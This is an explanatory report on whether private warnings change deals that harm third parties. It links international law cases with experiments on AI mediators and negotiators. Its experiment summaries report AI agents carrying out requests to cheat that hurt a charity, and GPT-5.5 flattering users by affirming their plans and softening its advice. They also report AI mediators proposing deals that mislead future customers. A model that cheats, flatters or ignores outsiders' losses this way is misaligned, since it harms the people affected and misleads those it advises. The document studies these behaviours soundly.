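A state can sometimes sue over harm done to others. *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Becker and Trapp, 2026) describes how The Gambia, thousands of miles from Myanmar, brought a case against it over the persecution of the Rohingya minority. This helps minorities that have no state of their own, such as the Kurds in 1975. But The Gambia could sue because both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, and no comparable treaty covers every harm that two states might agree to inflict on a third.

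### "We considered it"

If denial looks risky, A can admit that it knew and argue that it weighed the harm properly. This defence can work in environmental cases because states must take reasonable care but don't have to guarantee success. If A studied the flood, consulted C, lowered the embankments and built a holding basin, it may have met its duty even if an exceptional storm later floods a valley.

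A file recording only that ministers saw the map, discussed it for an hour and approved the clause is much less useful, because it proves that they knew but not that they took care. Belgrade claimed that it had been powerless to stop the killings at Srebrenica. The judges found this hard to reconcile with its influence over the Bosnian Serbs, and noted that it had not shown that it tried to prevent the killings. A therefore cannot defend itself with evidence of deliberation alone.

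The same file can therefore help A with the public and hurt it in court. In the opening example, a file that made A look conscientious halved the penalty for exposure, from 40 to 20. That cut A's felt cost to 7, less than its gain of 10, so the clause stayed in the deal.

Suppose C can sue, and the file would add 30 to what A expects to lose in court, raising the total penalty to 50. With concern for C (3) and the chance of a leak (0.2) unchanged, A's felt cost is 3 + 0.2 × 50 = 13, and A drops the clause. If no court can hear the case, the cost stays at 7. So whether documenting a warning protects C or A may depend on a jurisdiction clause in an unrelated treaty.

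### When the warning adds liability

Legally, a private warning matters most where responsibility depends on what a state actually knew, or where the state could not have found out for itself:

| Situation | Likely legal effect of a private warning |
|---|---|
| A helps B to do something unlawful | Can make A responsible, if A also has the necessary intention |
| A has influence over people who may commit genocide | Can start A's duty to act; if the risk was already obvious, mainly adds proof |
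| A's own project may cause serious damage in C | Mainly adds proof, unless A lacked the means to discover the risk |
| The deal harms C without breaking any rule | None |

The last row probably covers many real deals. When the United States and China agreed on purchases, Brazil stood to lose soybean sales to China. It had no legal right to those sales, so proof that the two governments had foreseen the loss would not have given it a case. In such deals, governments face only political penalties, including any audience cost at home.

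A warning also leaves only private knowledge when C has no court to go to, or when nobody discovers the record and the surrounding facts do not reveal what the state knew. This is more likely with harms that leave no physical trace. An outsider can measure a flood and look up where the embankments are, but would find it much harder to prove that a government expected its neighbour to persecute a minority after a border closed.

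A mediator who wants to use the law to help C could write to A and B, telling them that they may have to notify C and asking each for a written reply. C would then be more likely to learn of the flood risk before the embankments are built. But writing to them would also end the secrecy that may have persuaded A and B to listen to the mediator, and A might reasonably ask its lawyers whether to accept the letter.

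## Warnings from AI mediators: what experiments show so far

AI mediators could make controlled tests of warnings fairly cheap, but so far researchers have mostly used them to calm people down and help them reach agreements. Other experiments cover parts of the problem, such as how AI negotiators use information and whether people behave better after advice from a machine.

### Whose outcomes the mediation studies measured

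The best-known early system, the Habermas Machine (2024), was a language model that drafted statements for groups divided over political questions. According to *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026), groups with the AI mediator found common ground more often than groups with human mediators. Later studies turned from differences of opinion to disputes in which each side wants something from the other.

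Hale and colleagues used a simulated quarrel between a customer and an online seller over whether the seller sent the wrong basketball jersey. GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded quarrels and rated how badly each needed a mediator, from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 for quarrels that ended without a deal and 3.2 for those that ended with one. Then 106 people each compared a message the model wrote with one from an untrained human mediator, without knowing which was which, and 71 preferred the model's. The people in the quarrels never saw either message.

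In a second study, untrained humans mediated 98 live quarrels. When mediators stepped in at roughly the moments a later model would have chosen, 11 per cent of quarrels ended without a deal, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. The researchers did not control how the mediators behaved, so easier quarrels may explain some of the difference.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play the seller in live disputes with an AI buyer, with GPT-5, an untrained human or nobody as the mediator. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after GPT-5 intervened. It did not fall significantly in the other two groups. When the two sides had different priorities, GPT-5 seemed to help them find better deals than the human mediators did, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.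 Talks failed in 47 per cent of disputes with GPT-5, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

In a smaller study, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students talked to an AI or human mediator to prepare for a simulated argument between roommates.

| Study | What the AI did | Whose outcomes researchers measured |
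|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Drafted group statements | People in the group |
| Hale and colleagues | Wrote messages for recorded disputes; served as a yardstick for human mediators | Buyer and seller |
| Hale and Gratch | Mediated live | Buyer and seller |
| *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* | Prepared people for a dispute | The students themselves |

None of these studies measured how agreements affected people outside the dispute. In the jersey case, the obvious third party is the shop's future customers. The buyer and seller had each posted a negative review of the other and could bargain over withdrawing them. If the buyer deletes an accurate complaint in return for a refund, both score well, but the next customer knows less about the shop. GPT-5 proposed a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators, and some of its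 proposals had both sides rewrite their reviews. Such deals could be a small example of what Bazerman calls parasitic value creation.

GPT-5 was also not instructed to raise the point. Its instructions listed reasons to step in, such as personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstanding and unreasonable demands, but not harm to other people. An AI mediator with the same instructions in the river talks might help A and B agree on the embankments without mentioning C.

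### AI negotiators with exact information

A state might also let an AI agent read the warning and do the bargaining. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models used information when trading with copies of themselves. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own gains. In one condition an agent knew which of two goods its counterpart preferred, and in another it knew exactly how much its counterpart valued each.

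| Model | Share of possible gains, knowing only the other's preference | Share of possible gains, knowing exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Knowing the other side's exact values can help an agent find a good trade, but it also lets the agent work out how much it can demand before the other side would be better off refusing. In an invented example, A has two crates of timber and B has two crates of fish. A values each crate of timber at 2 and each crate of fish at 5, while B values timber at 6 and fish at 2. If they swap everything, A gains 6 and B gains 8. If A instead trades one crate of timber for both crates of fish, A gains 8 and B gains only 2, so their total gain falls from 14 to 10. B still does better than with no trade, so if A knows B's exact values, it can be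 confident that B has reason to accept.

GPT-6 Sol made more offers of this kind when it had exact values. In markets that gave the second agent more room for such offers, the number rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 made such offers too, but exact values also helped it find good trades it had been missing. When Erdogan and colleagues raised the number of goods to ten, good trades became harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

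These results are about the two traders' own gains, and the extra information was about the other trader, so they do not show what an agent would do with a warning about an outsider. However, an agent that follows an instruction to maximise A's gains gives no weight to C's losses, whatever A's ministers feel about C.

The warning could still make the bargaining worse. Suppose B's government would give up 5 units to prevent the flood, and A's agent works this out from B's reaction to the map. A's agent can then demand nearly 5 for a holding basin that costs A only 2. If B's agent refuses and time runs out, the embankments stay in the treaty as drafted. Something similar happened when the researchers had agents submit prices in an auction. With exact information, buyers generally offered less and sellers asked for more, so many worthwhile trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64 per cent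 of the possible gains, down from 95.

Before A lets an agent read the warning, its ministers would therefore have to decide how much C's losses matter and include that decision in the agent's instructions. The same applies to an AI mediator. In another test, Erdogan and colleagues used a mediator that aimed for the largest total gain both traders would accept, and exact information led to nearly ideal results. That total included only the traders' gains, so a mediator with this goal would recommend the river clause. It would reject the clause only if its goal also included C's losses.

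### Instructions that leave the harm unsaid

Ministers may prefer not to be so explicit. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed people a series of die rolls and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a computer program to report them.

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
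|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people get false reports without asking for them. Part of the drop in honesty comes from the researchers counting only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings as honest, but many people still chose the setting for maximum profit. Similarly, a minister can tell an agent to get the best deal for A without having to say that C should flood. A mediator could ask her to write down exactly what the agent should do about the embankment clause.

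AI agents also complied with requests to cheat more often than human agents did. In one experiment, people earned money and then declared it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross, so cheating hurt an outsider. Across this and the die task, human agents carried out only roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. AI agents carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. Köbis and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind current models, so the gap may have changed.

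An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, was the most reliable safeguard, while general reminders about fairness worked less well. By analogy, "do not accept the clause without a holding basin" would probably work better than "consider the neighbours".

### Whether people follow ethical advice from AI

If human negotiators stay in charge, an AI mediator's warning can change the deal only if they heed it. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning more for higher numbers. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98. AI advice to be honest left this almost unchanged, at 4.00, while AI advice to be dishonest raised it to 4.59. Advice from humans had similar effects, and knowing whether a human or an AI had written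 the advice made no difference.

The advice to be honest gave people no new facts, since they already knew what an honest report was, so this result is less discouraging than it looks. The experiment is better evidence about a mediator who urges A to be a good neighbour than about one who shows A that two valleys will flood. The effect of the dishonest advice is more worrying, because officials who want to keep the clause can look for an adviser who will give them an excuse.

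In a newer experiment with a much better model and a live conversation, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. On average they gave £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. The differences were not statistically significant. Given the spread of the results, talking to the AI could have lowered donations by as much as £10, but it probably did not raise them by more than about £1.

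People found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but it affirmed what they planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers, and never challenged them outright. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials, but when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37. An AI mediator could likewise soften a severe warning when talking to a minister who plainly wants the embankments. Maier and colleagues had not told the model to warn anyone or to encourage giving, so firmer instructions might prevent this.

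Other results conflict. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that people cooperated and gave more after human advice than after AI advice, and that the human advice appealed more to social norms. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which the chatbot's advice changed people's views on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Those people were only stating an opinion, which is much easier than giving up money.

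### The penalty for ignoring advice

One experiment comes close to measuring R, the extra penalty for having known about a harm. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) told 633 Americans about people who could either keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offsetting scheme. The Americans could spend their own points to punish these people, who lost three points for each point spent.

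| Advice before the selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment | Points the selfish person lost |
|---|---|---|
| To be generous | 6.12 | 18.4 |
| None | 5.41 | 16.2 |
| To be selfish | 4.34 | 13.0 |

Ignoring advice to be generous added about 2 points to the penalty, whether the advice came from a human or an AI. The selfish choice earned an extra 40 points, so even certain exposure would not have deterred many people. But the people who chose selfishly knew the facts with or without advice. Observers may judge a government more harshly if it learned of a flood only through a warning and went ahead anyway.

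Bad advice reduced the penalty more than ignoring good advice increased it. A government that fears a leak could therefore respond to the mediator's warning by asking for a second opinion, and the conversations with GPT-5.5 suggest that a chatbot might give a favourable one. Nobody in the punishment experiment received both kinds of advice, so it is unclear how observers would judge a government that received both.

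### What mediators say about AI in peace talks

Dialogue Action's *New Directions in Mediation & Conflict Resolution* (2025) reports on roundtables with experienced mediators, officials, academics and technology companies. It treats AI as an aid to human mediators and gives several reasons for caution. Moving too fast can produce a proposal that the parties are not ready for or cannot win support for at home. An AI system may also propose the solution it rates best without checking whether the parties would find it reasonable. An AI could probably estimate the flood damage on the last night of the talks, but A's officials might need weeks to accept the result.

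Mediators also sometimes withhold information or tell only part of the truth to keep talks moving, and Dialogue Action suggests that people may find this less acceptable in an AI. A human mediator might withhold the flood map until A and B have stopped arguing over the main terms, but the two states might not forgive an AI for doing the same.

The parties may also disagree about which AI to trust. Most large language models come from the United States and were trained mainly on English text. Dialogue Action suggests putting the same question to several models and letting the parties examine the answers together. Alternatively, it suggests that the parties build a joint forecasting tool, with full access to its data. This would suit the river talks well, because A and B could check the flood estimate themselves.

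Keeping an AI mediator's warnings secret is hard. In *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, Hirblinger (2022) repeats an observer's account of talks in Geneva on Iran's nuclear programme, where the organisers had removed all non-essential technical equipment from the room to prevent leaks. Negotiators that careful would want to know where an AI system stores its warnings and who can read them. Hirblinger also found that many peacemakers dislike the idea of AI in mediation, and argues that AI's output matters little unless the people in the talks accept it.

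These are opinions from people in the field, and some companies at the roundtables sell AI. Still, the opinions suggest a sensible division of work in which AI helps prepare the map and a human decides when and how to show it.

### An experiment that would answer the question

The missing experiment needs real money, a real outsider and bargainers who do not already know how much they could hurt her. It could use the amounts from the river example, divided by five. Two strangers would negotiate a contract online that pays them £6 each. An optional clause would pay each of them another £2 and take £6 from a third participant, who starts with £10 and takes no part in the talks. With no risk of exposure, a bargainer would want to drop the clause if their w were above a third, the same threshold as in the river example.

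Both bargainers read a file from which they could work out the £6 loss, although it does not state the figure. They reach a provisional deal, receive a message from a mediator and have ten minutes to change the terms. The researchers randomly vary three things:

- **Source:** a third of the pairs receive a warning from a human mediator, a third receive the same words from an AI mediator, and a third receive a neutral message of the same length.
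- **Privacy:** after every deal, a panel sees the terms and the outsider's loss, and can pay to reduce the bargainers' earnings. For half of the pairs the panel also sees the mediator's message, and the bargainers know this in advance.
- **Remedy:** for half of the pairs, the mediator also proposes a change that costs each bargainer 40p and saves the outsider £5. Pairs with the neutral message get the same proposal without being told whom it helps.

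The panel sees the loss every time, just as C would see the flood. When the panel can also see the message, any extra punishment for warned pairs measures R. The main outcome should be the outsider's earnings, since a higher rate of agreement could be bad for her. Researchers should ask the bargainers to estimate her loss only after they sign, because asking earlier would itself be a form of reality-testing.

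| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Warned pairs drop the clause even in private and without a remedy | They care about the outsider |
| They drop it only when the panel sees the warning | They fear exposure |
| They change it only when the mediator offers a remedy | They care a little, and the remedy is cheap |
| They estimate the loss correctly but keep the clause | They believe the warning but do not care enough |
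| Their estimates are no better than those of unwarned pairs | They did not believe the warning, or already knew |

With 80 pairs for each of the twelve combinations, the researchers would need 960 pairs and 960 outsiders, and would pay them roughly £20,000, plus the cost of the panel. If 70 per cent of unwarned pairs kept the clause, a sample this size would give a good chance of detecting a drop of about 11 percentage points after either mediator's warning. It would settle whether humans or AI deliver warnings better only if the gap between them was large. Reliably detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,560 pairs for each kind of mediator.

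Using identical words tests whether people care who warns them, but not whether an AI would deliver the warning properly. In another group, the AI could talk freely with the bargainers, and researchers could count how often it played down the outsider's loss. They could also run the experiment with AI bargainers, telling some to maximise their own earnings and others to count the outsider's losses as well. This would cost little and be a useful rehearsal, but it could not replace the experiment with people.

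Two further changes would bring the test closer to diplomacy. Researchers could have some bargainers represent an absent owner who receives the money, and warn either the bargainer or the owner. This would test whether the Mexico City court result, that information worked only when the worker was present, also holds for harm to others. Strangers with no grudge are a poor substitute for rival states, so researchers could also pair people who had already cost each other money in an earlier game.
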